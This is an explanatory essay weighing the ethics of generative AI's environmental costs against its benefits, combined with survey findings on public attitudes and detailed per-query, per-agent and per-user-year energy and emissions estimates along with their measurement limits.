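# Should the environmental costs of generative AI count against using it?

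## What is the worry, and what kind of reason would it be?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or code on request, and its best-known form is chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need electricity to run and often water for cooling. Making the computers also takes mined minerals and a lot of energy. Because of this, some people conclude that they should use generative AI sparingly or not at all. Others, including some climate professionals, think this is a mistake. The dispute is partly about the amounts involved, which companies have only partly disclosed, and partly about the ethical question of what people owe others when their own share in a common harm is very small.

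Hannah Ritchie, who writes about climate data, describes her own worry in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* She had come across the rule of thumb that a ChatGPT question takes ten times the energy of a Google search. She felt guilty about choosing the option that used more energy, and wondered whether to keep chatbots for questions where the longer answer would really help. When she looked for the number, she found estimates that differed by a factor of ten, and she suspects the lower one is nearer the truth. She complains that the companies know the right figure but don't disclose it, so everyone else has to guess.

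Other published estimates also differ. BERA's *The environmental ethics of Generative AI* says a query uses up to thirty times as much energy as a web search, and Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025) gives about five grams of carbon dioxide per query, compared with Ritchie's two or three. Furze's *Teaching AI Ethics 2025* (2025) attributes part of the problem to many estimates being based on older models, about which developers released more information. Those estimates may be too low for newer models if these train on far more data, or too high if they run on better algorithms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did give a figure of about 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT prompt in June 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded at the time. But even an exact energy figure would not establish the emissions.

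### Energy, carbon and what counts as one use

A watt-hour (Wh) is a unit of energy; a 10-watt bulb uses one in six minutes. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills, is a thousand watt-hours. Emissions are measured in grams or tonnes of CO2e, which expresses greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Multiplying the energy used by the carbon intensity gives the emissions from running the machines, but not from making them.

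Furze cites an estimate for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, that shows how much the carbon intensity of the grid matters. Building the model took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted about 552 tonnes of CO2e, or roughly 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same computation would have emitted about 64 tonnes.

That figure is for training, the one-time computation that builds a model from data. Inference is the computation a finished model runs each time it answers a request. Someone who decides not to ask a question avoids the inference but cannot undo the training, although many people holding back might affect how much training companies do next.

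An agent is a model that carries out a delegated task in many steps. A person who asks an agent to repair a program types a single request, but the agent may run the model many times as it reads files, tries a change and tests the result. "One use of AI" can therefore involve one run of the model or many. Ritchie's reassurance applies to people who ask a chatbot text questions, and she says it may not hold for those who generate a lot of high-quality video and audio.

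### Four questions in one

Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, separates whether a model is useful for a task from whether anyone ought to use it, and complains that critics of AI rarely state the system of ethics behind their arguments. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to AI's defenders as well. Much of the confusion comes from treating the following four questions as if they were one:

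1. Does the environmental cost give any reason at all against using generative AI?
2. If it does, how strong is that reason?
3. Whose duty follows from it: the user's, an institution's, the company's or the state's?
4. What lies on the other side of the scale?

Matthew Roling, a climate academic interviewed by Kellogg Insight, slides between three questions: whether AI's emissions give people a reason not to use it, how strong that reason is, and whether it creates a duty. People are surprised that he uses AI tools, since he is supposed to be "the climate person". He replies that he need only eat two fewer hamburgers a year to make up for it. On his figures, two hamburgers emit four to six kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 800 to 1,200 queries, which supports the view that the reason is weak. But he also implicitly concedes that the reason exists, because someone with no reason to avoid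 the emissions would have nothing to make up for. Roling then concludes that the burden belongs with companies and regulators. That claim about duty needs a separate argument, because each user could still have a tiny duty even if each user's emissions are tiny.

The kind of reason at issue is what philosophers call a pro tanto reason, one that counts for or against an act but that other reasons can outweigh. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go. If a neighbour suddenly needs driving to hospital, that need outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts, which is why the friend should get a call and an apology. If the friend cancels, however, the promise is no longer a reason to go at all.

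The environmental objection to AI could fail in two ways. The reason it gives against using AI may be real but outweighed if, for example, feedback on a student's essay is worth more than the emissions. Or a single request may make no difference to any harm, in which case there is no reason of that sort. The difference matters because even a weak reason decides the question where the benefit is close to nothing, as with a joke picture that nobody wanted. St. Olaf College's *2026 NSSE Shorts* (2026), which summarises what students at an American college wrote about AI, includes a comment that argues this way. The student felt no need for AI in order to do well, and so found it "extremely unnecessary" to add to the waste of water and other resources. That argument requires only that a query does some damage, even if it is small.

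The parties who might have a duty to address these costs differ in what they can do. Furze would rather ask whether a large language model for a whole school system, as Estonia has agreed to introduce, is the best use of resources than count individual teachers' prompts. Roling points out that corporate customers can switch to the supplier with the lowest emissions, and recalls a video-game producer who weighed the carbon intensity of server farms when choosing a cloud company. A student with a free chatbot account can't apply that kind of financial pressure. Still, one party's duty does not by itself release another, just as a town's duty to clean its streets doesn't give anyone permission to drop litter.

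The American public seems to spread responsibility in a similar way. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports a July 2026 poll of 3,424 US adults. About two in three said that oil and gas companies, the federal government and large businesses have a lot of responsibility for addressing climate change, and four in ten said the same of individuals. The question was about climate change in general, so the answers don't show how much responsibility people think chatbot users have.

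The environmental costs have to be weighed against the benefits of use, such as time saved or a concept finally understood. AI may also do other kinds of harm, and it matters who suffers them. Emissions harm others, many of whom get nothing from the request that caused them. One St. Olaf student added that low-income communities feel the environmental costs of data centres hardest. Lost practice in writing or reasoning mainly harms the user. On the ordinary view, an adult may accept a risk to herself for something she wants, but she can't accept one on a stranger's behalf. If she chooses badly for herself, she has been imprudent but has wronged no one. A small harm to others can therefore raise a moral objection where a larger harm to oneself raises only a prudential one, though the prudential one may be the better reason to stop.

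The line is not perfectly sharp. Kant held that people also have duties to themselves. Another St. Olaf student argued that classmates who let AI summarise the assigned reading also make the discussion worse for everyone else.

### Do people act on the worry?

Concern about AI's environmental impact has grown quickly. In the poll Labow reports, 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned, up from 41% in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 38% to 60%. It is harder to establish whether people change what they do.

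*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence. It covered 868 researchers who write programs for their work, nearly all of them at American universities, in July and August 2025. Only those who had never tried AI coding tools, or had tried them and stopped, were asked an open question about why, and they gave 210 answers. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues classed 45 of these, about 21%, as ethical concerns, a category that also covered objections to how companies train their models and general mistrust of AI. Twenty-five answers named the environment, which is 12% of the answers and under 3% of the whole sample. The respondents were a convenience sample, recruited largely through mailing lists. One judged that the environmental and social impacts were not worth the small amount of time saved.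 This treats the impacts as a pro tanto reason, one that counts against using AI but can be outweighed, and that in this case outweighs a small benefit.

A count of non-users misses people who cut back without stopping. *Relief or displacement?* (2025), an interview study of teachers, found several who had done this. One, an elementary school teacher, "pulled back" after seeing how much water AI uses. These teachers were a small subset of those interviewed, and the study can't be used to estimate how common they are elsewhere.

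*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) gives a better idea of how common the worry is. It reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates from December 2025, in which 23% said the environmental impact made them less likely to use AI for their studies, up from 15% a year before. Yet 95% used AI in some way. At most 5% avoided it completely, so at least 18% must have been put off by the environmental impact and used AI anyway. These students may be hypocrites, or they may think the environmental impact is a real reason not to use AI but that something else usually outweighs it.

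In spring 2026, 374 students at St. Olaf commented on AI for learning and on what had influenced their decision. Students raised environmental concerns in 28% of the comments, without being given a list of concerns. Here too, students' behavior did not always match their views. Of the 87 who wrote strongly against generative AI, almost two dozen had used it "rarely" or "sometimes" that year, though some may have had to for a course.

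Kaye (2026), in *Taking no seriously*, concludes that the environment, though a sincere concern, is also a respectable way to voice a vaguer distrust of AI and its makers. Kaye surveyed about a hundred American adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week, asking them to explain why, first in their own words and then from a list of 25 reasons. Only 7% mentioned the environment unprompted, but 62% selected it from the list, more than selected any other reason. The sample is small and Kaye's company, Inflection AI, builds AI, but a gap of 55 points is too wide to be sampling error.

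It is less clear what the gap means. Most of these people had no use for a chatbot, so they may have had a real objection that played no part in their decision. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the same indifference in a much larger survey. It found that 51% of US adults never use chatbots, and that 60% of those give lack of interest as a major reason. The survey offered five possible reasons and the environment was not among them, so it doesn't show how many Americans avoid chatbots on environmental grounds. In any case, what motivates people is a separate matter from what would justify them, and a reason can be good even when someone cites it as cover for a grudge.

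People who do hold back from using generative AI may miss out on its benefits. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) uses two waves of a British government survey from 2023 and 2024, with about 9,200 respondents. About 21% of men used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly, compared with 15.5% of women, and the gap was especially wide among people worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. The data are old for this subject and cannot prove that worry causes people to abstain. But if it does, the people who respond most to a harm to others are losing benefits that everyone else keeps. Stephany and Duszynski take this as a reason to reduce the harm instead of persuading women to worry less.

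### The main answers

One answer is that the environmental impact is negligible. Andy Masley, a newsletter writer quoted in TidBITS's *Why Using ChatGPT Is Not Bad for the Environment*, asks whether to boycott or limit ChatGPT for the climate's sake and answers "No". Ritchie checked his assumptions and agrees about everyday text use, but insists that AI's total energy demand is a problem. Others think people must refuse to use AI, like the St. Olaf students who wrote that nobody should ever use it. Roling places responsibility on companies and states. Still others favor caution until the data exist; a St. Olaf student close to this view wants people to wait for federal regulation and a plan to change AI's consumption of resources. Willison thinks the risks of using language models carelessly deserve warnings far more than the carbon does, and that shaming people out of using ChatGPT on environmental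 grounds may itself be unethical.

Several of these views are compatible. Ritchie's view of the individual's footprint is consistent with Roling's view of who should act, and Willison could accept both. Even the claim that a query does negligible damage conflicts with refusing to use generative AI only if the refusal depends on how much damage a query does. Someone who objects to taking part in the practice at all can accept all of Masley's numbers and still refuse.

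## How much carbon does one use emit?

The carbon intensity of electricity is public, so the main difficulty in working out a request's emissions is estimating how much energy it uses. Researchers have three ways of doing this.

A company can meter the energy its own machines use and divide by the number of requests they handled. This gives the best evidence, but only the company can produce it. Outsiders can meter an open model, which anyone can download and run. This is also a real measurement, but the model may not much resemble ChatGPT or Claude, and the computer may be far less busy than a commercial one. A third method is to calculate the energy from the hardware's power draw, its speed and the amount of text it has to process.

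Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. 100 tokens make about 75 English words. A model processes its input all at once but produces its output one token at a time. In an ordinary chat, producing the output takes most of the energy.

### Google's measurement

Google is the only big chatbot company that has published a metered energy figure along with its method. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, start from the measurement boundary, the list of what an estimate counts. Theirs has four items:

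- the specialised chips that run the model
- the ordinary processors and memory in the same computers
- machines that stand idle so that the service can cope with a surge or a breakdown
- the data centre's overhead, mainly cooling and power conversion

They left out training, the user's own device and the internet connection between the two.

They then identified every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that sort and route prompts, and the machines that ran each of them. They measured the power the machines drew at the power supply, recorded how long each one worked and how long it stood idle, and multiplied power by time to get energy. To add the overhead, they multiplied by the ratio of the data centre's total consumption to that of its computers, about 1.1 at Google. Finally, they divided the total for a day or longer by the number of prompts in that period.

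This gave Elsworth and colleagues an average for each model, but they still needed one number for the whole app. A few prompts use far more energy than the rest and would pull up a simple average. So they ranked the models by energy per prompt and counted through the day's prompts, starting with the model that used the least, until they reached the middle prompt. The published figure is the average for the model that served that prompt, which was 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh of this, or 58%, the processors and memory for 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and overhead for about 0.02 Wh each.

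For someone who types everyday questions into Gemini, 0.24 Wh per prompt is probably the best figure available. It is a poor guide to heavier use, because it would be the same however much energy the prompts sent to the most energy-hungry models took. For the same reason, multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total. Google also didn't publish how long the typical prompt was or which model answered it.

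The figure had fallen 33-fold in a year, so the same calculation would have given about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models. But the figure depends on which model handles the median prompt, so it also falls when a company moves everyday questions to a smaller model. Either way, estimates from 2023 or 2024 are a poor guide to chatbots today.

Google estimates that one prompt emits 0.03 grams of CO2e, about 0.023 grams from electricity and 0.010 grams mostly from making the hardware. For the electricity, Google used a carbon intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which credits it for the clean power it buys under contract. The grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams. At that intensity, the same prompt emits about 0.09 grams, three times as much. The higher figure is fairer for comparing a prompt with a kettle or a fridge, since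 people normally calculate the emissions of household appliances from the grid's carbon intensity.

### Other figures for a short answer

At Microsoft, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) calculated a similar number in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. Suppose a server draws 7,000 watts and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. Each token then takes 3.5 joules, and a 300-token answer takes 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh. Adding 20% for overhead brings the total to 0.35 Wh. The researchers ran this kind of calculation 10,000 times for each of several large open models, using speeds from published benchmarks and drawing the server's power, the overhead and the answer length at random from plausible ranges. For models roughly the size of those behind commercial chatbots, the median was 0.31 Wh, and half the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60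 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues' comparison with other studies helps explain why published figures differ so much. Two groups measured the energy use of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, at the same numerical precision. One got 1.72 Wh per query and the other 0.08 Wh. The higher figure comes from a test that sent the model one request at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which is called batching, so the energy used to run the chips is shared among them. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that tests without batching overstate the energy use of a real service by 4 to 20 times.

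They all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low numbers, and they assumed busy, well-run servers. But their method doesn't seem to underestimate energy use. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, it estimates 0.39 Wh, while two separate sets of measurements gave 0.21 Wh, though mostly for the chips alone.

Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT is harder to assess because OpenAI has not explained what it includes or whether anyone measured it. It is close to the other two figures, which makes a large error less likely, but on its own it would deserve little weight.

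*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a higher figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That share should be counted when estimating the energy needed to provide chatbots at all, but not when estimating what one more message adds. Even at 0.6 Wh, an average American household would need to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

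The French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token answer from its chatbot, many times Google's figure. The study behind this number covers the whole life cycle of a large model. Mistral did not publish the energy used per answer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the way emissions were counted.

A convenient round number for converting watt-hours into emissions is 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the world average at 435 grams of CO2 in 2025 and expects it to fall by 3.7% a year. At 400 grams, an answer that uses 0.34 Wh emits about 0.14 grams. Ritchie and Kellogg Insight gave two to five grams per query, which is about 15 to 37 times as much.

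The rule of thumb that first worried Ritchie, that a ChatGPT request uses about ten times as much energy as a Google search, is also out of date. It came from an early estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT request and Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search. Current estimates for a chatbot request are about equal to that 2009 search figure. However, a search probably takes less energy now than it did in 2009, so a chatbot request may still use more.

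### Longer answers, images and video

Published estimates can differ because they count different parts of the system or describe different tasks. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) addresses both problems with a public database of 134 estimates from 13 sources. The database records what each estimate counts and adjusts the estimate to a common boundary, which includes the whole server and the data centre's overhead but excludes idle machines and hardware manufacturing.

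Bahi multiplies an estimate by 1.72 if the source metered only the chips, and by 1.13 if it counted the whole server but not the overhead. Of the 132 estimates that give an energy value, he leaves the other 110 unchanged. The factor of 1.72 is the ratio of Google's full figure to its figure for the chips. It is slightly too high, because Google's full figure includes idle machines and Bahi's boundary doesn't, but it affects only three estimates. The correction also can't account for how busy the machines were. For example, Google gave a second, narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the chips in its most efficient data centres. Multiplying that by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, still well below Google's full figure of 0.24 Wh.

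The choice of estimates to compare matters more than the adjustment. The database has 33 estimates for a short chat answer, ranging from 0.03 Wh for a small open model to 3.3 Wh in a 2023 estimate for ChatGPT. Bahi keeps the seven for recent commercial assistants or similar large services and takes their median, 0.34 Wh. The median of all 33 is 0.45 Wh, so the selection greatly narrows the range but changes the median little.

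Five of the seven figures describe ChatGPT's or Gemini's standard model, or a typical large service, and fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only Google's comes from documented metering. Altman's has no stated method, and the other three are calculations, at least two of which assume the same Nvidia chip, so the five figures don't count as five separate measurements. Still, Google's measurement and the outsiders' calculations would be unlikely to agree so closely if either were badly wrong.

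There is less evidence for everything else. The table gives Bahi's reference values and their ranges, the emissions at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the number of sources for each value.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Emissions (g CO2e) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 0.14 | 5 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 1.2 | 2 |
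| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 1.9 | 2 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 50 | 2 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 60 | 1 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 860 | 2 |

Before giving a reasoning answer, a model writes out a long chain of working, much of which the user may never see. Nine of the ten estimates behind the 4.7 Wh figure come from a single modelling study. The tenth, from Oviedo and colleagues, is 3.91 Wh for answers with a median length of 5,000 tokens, so the figure has some independent support. On either estimate, a reasoning answer uses 13 or 14 times as much energy as a short one.

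Metered tests of open models show a smaller increase. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran 86 versions of these models on seven sets of test problems and measured the chips' energy use. In models that can run with reasoning on or off, switching it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. This is compatible with the larger ratio, which compares long reasoning with a brief chat reply. Yang and Armour gave the same model the same problems both ways, and many of these were in mathematics, science or programming, where the answer is probably fairly long even without reasoning. Someone who leaves reasoning on for a simple question could see an increase anywhere between the two ratios, depending on how much the model writes.

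Yang and Armour also found a weakness in the third method, calculating from token counts. When they ranked models by tokens generated, 18 to 24% of pairs were in the wrong order for energy use. Two models that wrote almost the same amount differed 23-fold in energy. A token count is therefore useful for comparing jobs on one model but unreliable for comparing models, and most estimates for closed models are based on little else.

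Generating a video takes anywhere from 4.3 Wh with one open model to 944 Wh with another, a factor of 220, so the reference value for video is of little use. No company has published a measurement for its own commercial video model. The evidence supports Ritchie's caution that her reassurance about text may not apply to people who make a lot of video. Images are less of a concern, since generating one takes 1.2 Wh, about as much energy as three or four short answers.

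### Agents

An agent uses much more energy than a chatbot because one short message can set off five or ten very long requests to the model. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) describes what happens when a programmer asks Claude Code to get to know a project. Before the programmer types anything, the model's input already contains about 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. The model responds with a command to list some files. The program on the programmer's laptop runs it and sends back the result, along with the instructions and the whole conversation so far. The model then outputs another command, and the cycle repeats.

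*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of eight leading models on a standard set of programming tasks, likewise found that agents use far more tokens than a chat about code does.

Most of those tokens are text that the model has already processed. Providers keep the intermediate results in a temporary cache so that the model does not have to reprocess the text each time. Reading from the cache takes less energy than processing fresh text, but no provider has disclosed how much less. Estimates of agents' energy use depend heavily on this difference.

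Couch, who works in software and often runs two or three agents at once, made his estimate in January 2026 from the logs on his own computer. He used Epoch AI's estimate that a request with about 100,000 tokens of input and 530 of output takes 40 Wh. He divided this between input and output using Anthropic's prices, which were five times as high per token for output. That gives about 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Reading from the cache cost a tenth of the input price, so he put it at 39 Wh per million tokens. From these rates and his logs, he estimated that his median session used 41 Wh and his median working day 1,300 Wh.

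Prices are a questionable guide to energy use because companies set them for commercial reasons, and Couch himself calls the assumption "pretty silly". He checked his result by scaling it up to all of Anthropic's revenue, which implies that answering requests draws about 85 megawatts, close to a separate estimate of at least 80. The result is therefore unlikely to be off by a factor of ten or more, though a factor of two or three is possible.

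In August 2026 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather published a similar estimate in The Climate Brink, *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks, his 1,138 prompts to Claude Code triggered more than 14,000 runs of the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cache reads. He converted the tokens to energy using three published sets of rates, including Couch's, and assumed that a cache read uses between 1% and 25% as much energy as fresh input. His best estimate was 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh a day. Applying the per-prompt rate for chatbots would have given about 0.3 kWh for the eight weeks.

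Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, nearly 15 times as much as Couch's, mainly because it processed around ten million tokens and Couch's processed fewer than 600,000. Different assumptions about energy explain little of the gap. Sessions vary so much in the amount of work they involve that "a session" is almost useless as a unit.

The agent figures in Bahi's table come entirely from these two people's logs. The 150 Wh for a task is Hausfather's estimate alone, and the 2,150 Wh for a developer's day is the midpoint between Couch's 1,300 and Hausfather's 3,000. Both men probably use agents more than most people do.

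Two later studies suggest that the energy per token may be higher than either assumed. In November, *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (Wickham, 2026) instead estimated energy use from spending. Wickham, who develops software for data analysis, began with Kimi K3, an open model for which the hardware and its speed are public. He estimated that a server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws 17.5 kilowatts, including overhead, and processes 93 billion tokens a month, or 0.14 kWh per million tokens. He pays $0.69 per million tokens for Kimi K3, so each dollar buys about 0.2 kWh. He assumed the same ratio for the closed models he uses. On that basis, the $5,871 he spent in a little over six months corresponds to about 1,200 kWh. This is equivalent to 2,200 kWh and 780 kilograms of CO2 a year.

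The weak point is again the link between price and energy, and Wickham admits that models may not be rationally priced. If a company charges a higher margin than Kimi's provider does, his method overstates the energy. But applying Kimi K3's rate to all of the roughly six billion tokens in his logs would only lower the total from 1,200 kWh to about 840 kWh.

The other study, *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026), directly estimates the energy used in re-reading. It analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, in which 95% of the tokens were cache reads. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that works from the length of the output and ignores the input, gave about 10 kWh. The study's own model, which includes the energy the chips spend going back over stored text for every new token, gave about 250 kWh for the same work.

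EcoLogits' estimate must be too low for this kind of use, because rereading 150,000 stored tokens takes some energy. The 250 kWh estimate is also uncertain, because Vartziotis and colleagues tested the underlying model only on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, and the engineer's requests were hundreds of times longer. Applying Couch's rates to the engineer's token counts gives about 67 kWh, which is between the two estimates.

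The four estimates, per million tokens processed, are 53 Wh (The Climate Brink), 69 Wh (Couch), 200 Wh (Wickham) and about 250 Wh (Vartziotis and colleagues). Bahi used the two lowest for his table, so his values seem to me more likely to be too low than too high. But nobody has metered a commercial agent's energy use, and this evidence is too weak to justify multiplying his values by four.

### Three users over a year

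Someone who asks a chatbot 20 short questions a day, at 0.34 Wh each, uses 6.8 Wh a day, or about 2.5 kWh a year. At 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, that emits about 1 kilogram a year. The lowest and highest figures in Bahi's range for a short answer give half a kilogram and 3 kilograms.

The second person uses AI in more varied ways. Bahi's example of a mixed day has 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, one question about a long document, two images and one agent task, which together use 176 Wh. Repeated daily, that is 64 kWh a year and about 26 kilograms of CO2e, with a range from 10 to 65. The agent task accounts for 85% of the energy. Without it, this person would emit less than 4 kilograms a year.

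The third is a developer who uses coding agents 230 days a year. At 2,150 Wh a day, this takes about 495 kWh and emits about 200 kilograms a year. Bahi's range for a developer's day gives 110 to 540 kilograms a year.

An average European is responsible for about 9 tonnes of CO2e a year. The person who asks 20 questions a day adds about 0.01% to that, the mixed user about 0.3%, and the developer a little over 2%. The shares are roughly half as large for an average American, whose footprint The Climate Brink puts at about 18 tons.

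By Roling's figures, one hamburger emits two to three kilograms, so 20 questions a day for a year emit less than half as much as one hamburger. The developer's agents emit as much as 65 to 100 hamburgers. Roling claims that eating two fewer hamburgers a year would make up for his own use of AI. That is more than someone who only chats would need to give up, and far too few for a developer like this one.

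The source of the electricity could change all three results. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models by matching them to open models that the group has metered. By default, it assumes that the data centre burns gas on site and emits 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, which puts the developer's emissions at about 320 kilograms a year. At the 94 grams per kilowatt-hour that Google claims after counting its clean-power contracts, they would be below 50 kilograms. The developer usually can't find out which figure is more accurate. Anthropic, for example, doesn't disclose where its data centres are or what powers them.

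Some people use far more than this developer does. Hausfather estimated that his own use emits about 370 kilograms a year, roughly half the emissions of a return flight between San Francisco and New York. Wickham's 780 kilograms would be almost 9% of an average European's footprint, but it is small compared with the 25,400 kilograms he estimates for the 45 flights he took in the past year.

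## What is still unmeasured, and how wrong could the estimates be?

The yearly totals for the three users, about 1, 26 and 200 kilograms of CO2e, are calculated from Bahi's reference values and an assumed carbon intensity. The reference values leave out idle machines, hardware manufacture and training, which makes the totals too low, but the assumed carbon intensity may make them too high.

### Parts of the system that estimates omit

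Bahi checked what 132 published energy estimates cover. Of these, 127 include the AI chips, 112 the rest of the server, and 94 the data centre's overhead. Only one fully counts idle machines, and none of the figures for a single task includes the energy used to make the hardware. Five, including Sam Altman's figure for ChatGPT, come with no explanation of what they cover.

Each of these omissions makes an estimate too low, but usually not by much. Idle machines account for 10% of the energy in Google's measurement. Manufacturing makes up most of the 0.010 grams per prompt that Google adds to the emissions from electricity. This amount is about a third of Google's published total, mainly because Google treats most of its electricity as clean. It would be about a tenth if the electricity were counted at the average emissions intensity of the local grids.

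Estimates miss more energy when researchers read only the power sensors on the AI chips, known as GPUs. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 50 standard programming tasks on a server with two current Nvidia GPUs, and metered the whole server as well as its parts. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, of which the GPUs drew 785. The ordinary processors drew another 333, partly because an agent runs commands and tests between its calls to the model. Between calls, the GPUs' power fell from about 800 watts to 150 while the processors kept working. Across this and two other kinds of work, readings from the GPUs alone missed 41 to 45% of the server's power.

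Anyone who starts from such a reading has to multiply it by 1.7 or 1.8 and then add the building's cooling. Luo and colleagues tested one server and one mid-sized model, so the exact factor won't apply everywhere. The factor hardly affects Bahi's reference values, because only three of his estimates needed this kind of correction.

The same experiment suggests that a wrong guess about how busy the machines are can distort an estimate more than leaving out the processors or the cooling, and can make it either too high or too low. The server used 63 times as much energy per token of output when it ran the agent as when it answered a steady stream of chat requests together. One programming task took about 830 Wh, more than five times Bahi's value for an agent task. That is probably too high for a service such as Claude Code, because a commercial provider would fill the agent's pauses with other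 customers' requests.

### Training and failed experiments

To work out each request's share of the training energy, an analyst divides the total by the number of requests the model will answer before its company retires it. Both numbers are hard to estimate. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a review of measurement methods, explain that estimates of training emissions vary a lot with what the analyst counts. Besides carrying out the final run, developers search for good settings, compare designs, prepare data and abandon runs that fail.

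The training energy per request depends heavily on how many requests a model serves. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Spread over a billion requests, that is about 1.3 Wh each, several times the energy of a short answer today, but over a hundred billion it is a negligible 0.013 Wh. For the leading commercial models, outsiders know neither the training energy nor the number of requests. The energy used in failed experiments is also hard to assign, because one line of research may contribute to several models or to none, and any rule for dividing its energy among them is a convention.

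One way around this is to estimate the split between training and inference over a model's life. Kim and colleagues report that inference may take more than 90% of the computing. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) cites an Amazon Web Services report that inference takes nearly 90% of the energy. If training takes the other 10%, including it raises the energy of each request by about 11%. If development takes as much energy as answering requests, including it doubles the figure.

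The lower correction probably suits a model that stays in service for years. A laboratory that replaces its models every few months spreads each one's training over fewer requests. Epoch AI's figure of 0.6 Wh for a short message, which includes a share for development, is about twice the usual one, though other differences may explain part of the gap. The correction can only raise the estimate, and an increase of between 10% and 100% seems reasonable.

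### Why the typical prompt misleads

Suppose someone sends ten requests in a day: nine questions with short answers, at 0.34 Wh each, and one task for a coding agent, at 150 Wh. The median is 0.34 Wh, and multiplying it by ten gives 3.4 Wh. The person actually used about 153 Wh, 45 times as much. Multiplying the mean, 15.3 Wh, by ten gives the right total, although none of the requests used that amount.

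A median such as Google's describes a typical prompt well, but it is a mistake to multiply it by a number of prompts to get a total.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimated the size of this mistake for Australian universities. They built a two-stage model called SULLEE. The first stage simulates six kinds of single request, from general chat to what they call deep problem solving. For each request, it samples plausible input and output lengths, then calculates how long a server would take and how much power it would draw. Because companies keep the designs of their best models secret, Garland and Heneghan used four stand-ins based on large open models. They added 31% for uneven demand, networking and spare machines, an allowance they took from Oviedo and colleagues and describe as partly illustrative.

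In Garland and Heneghan's model, the median request used 0.297 Wh, close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, although they had not tuned the model to match those figures. The mean was 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times as much. A general chat request averaged 0.261 Wh and a deep problem-solving request 5.464 Wh, about 21 times as much. The heaviest 10% of requests used 57.8% of the electricity, and the heaviest 1% used 22.6%.

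The second stage scales this up to a university with 20,000 students and its staff. It randomly draws how many people use AI each week, how many messages they send, what they ask for and how many further model calls each message triggers. In the 2026 scenario, people send about 17.2 million messages a year, triggering 19.4 million calls. Multiplying the messages by the median of 0.297 Wh each gives about 5.1 MWh a year. The full model gives 17.3 MWh, about 3.4 times as much. Most of the difference comes from using the median instead of the mean, and a small part comes from the calls that users never see.

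That 17.3 is the average across simulations, the middle 90% of which ran from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours a year, a factor of 15. The range is wide because Garland and Heneghan had to guess the model's design, the mix of tasks and the number of active users, and a wrong guess about any of these affects every request. Chance differences between single requests explain almost none of the range, because they cancel out over millions of messages.

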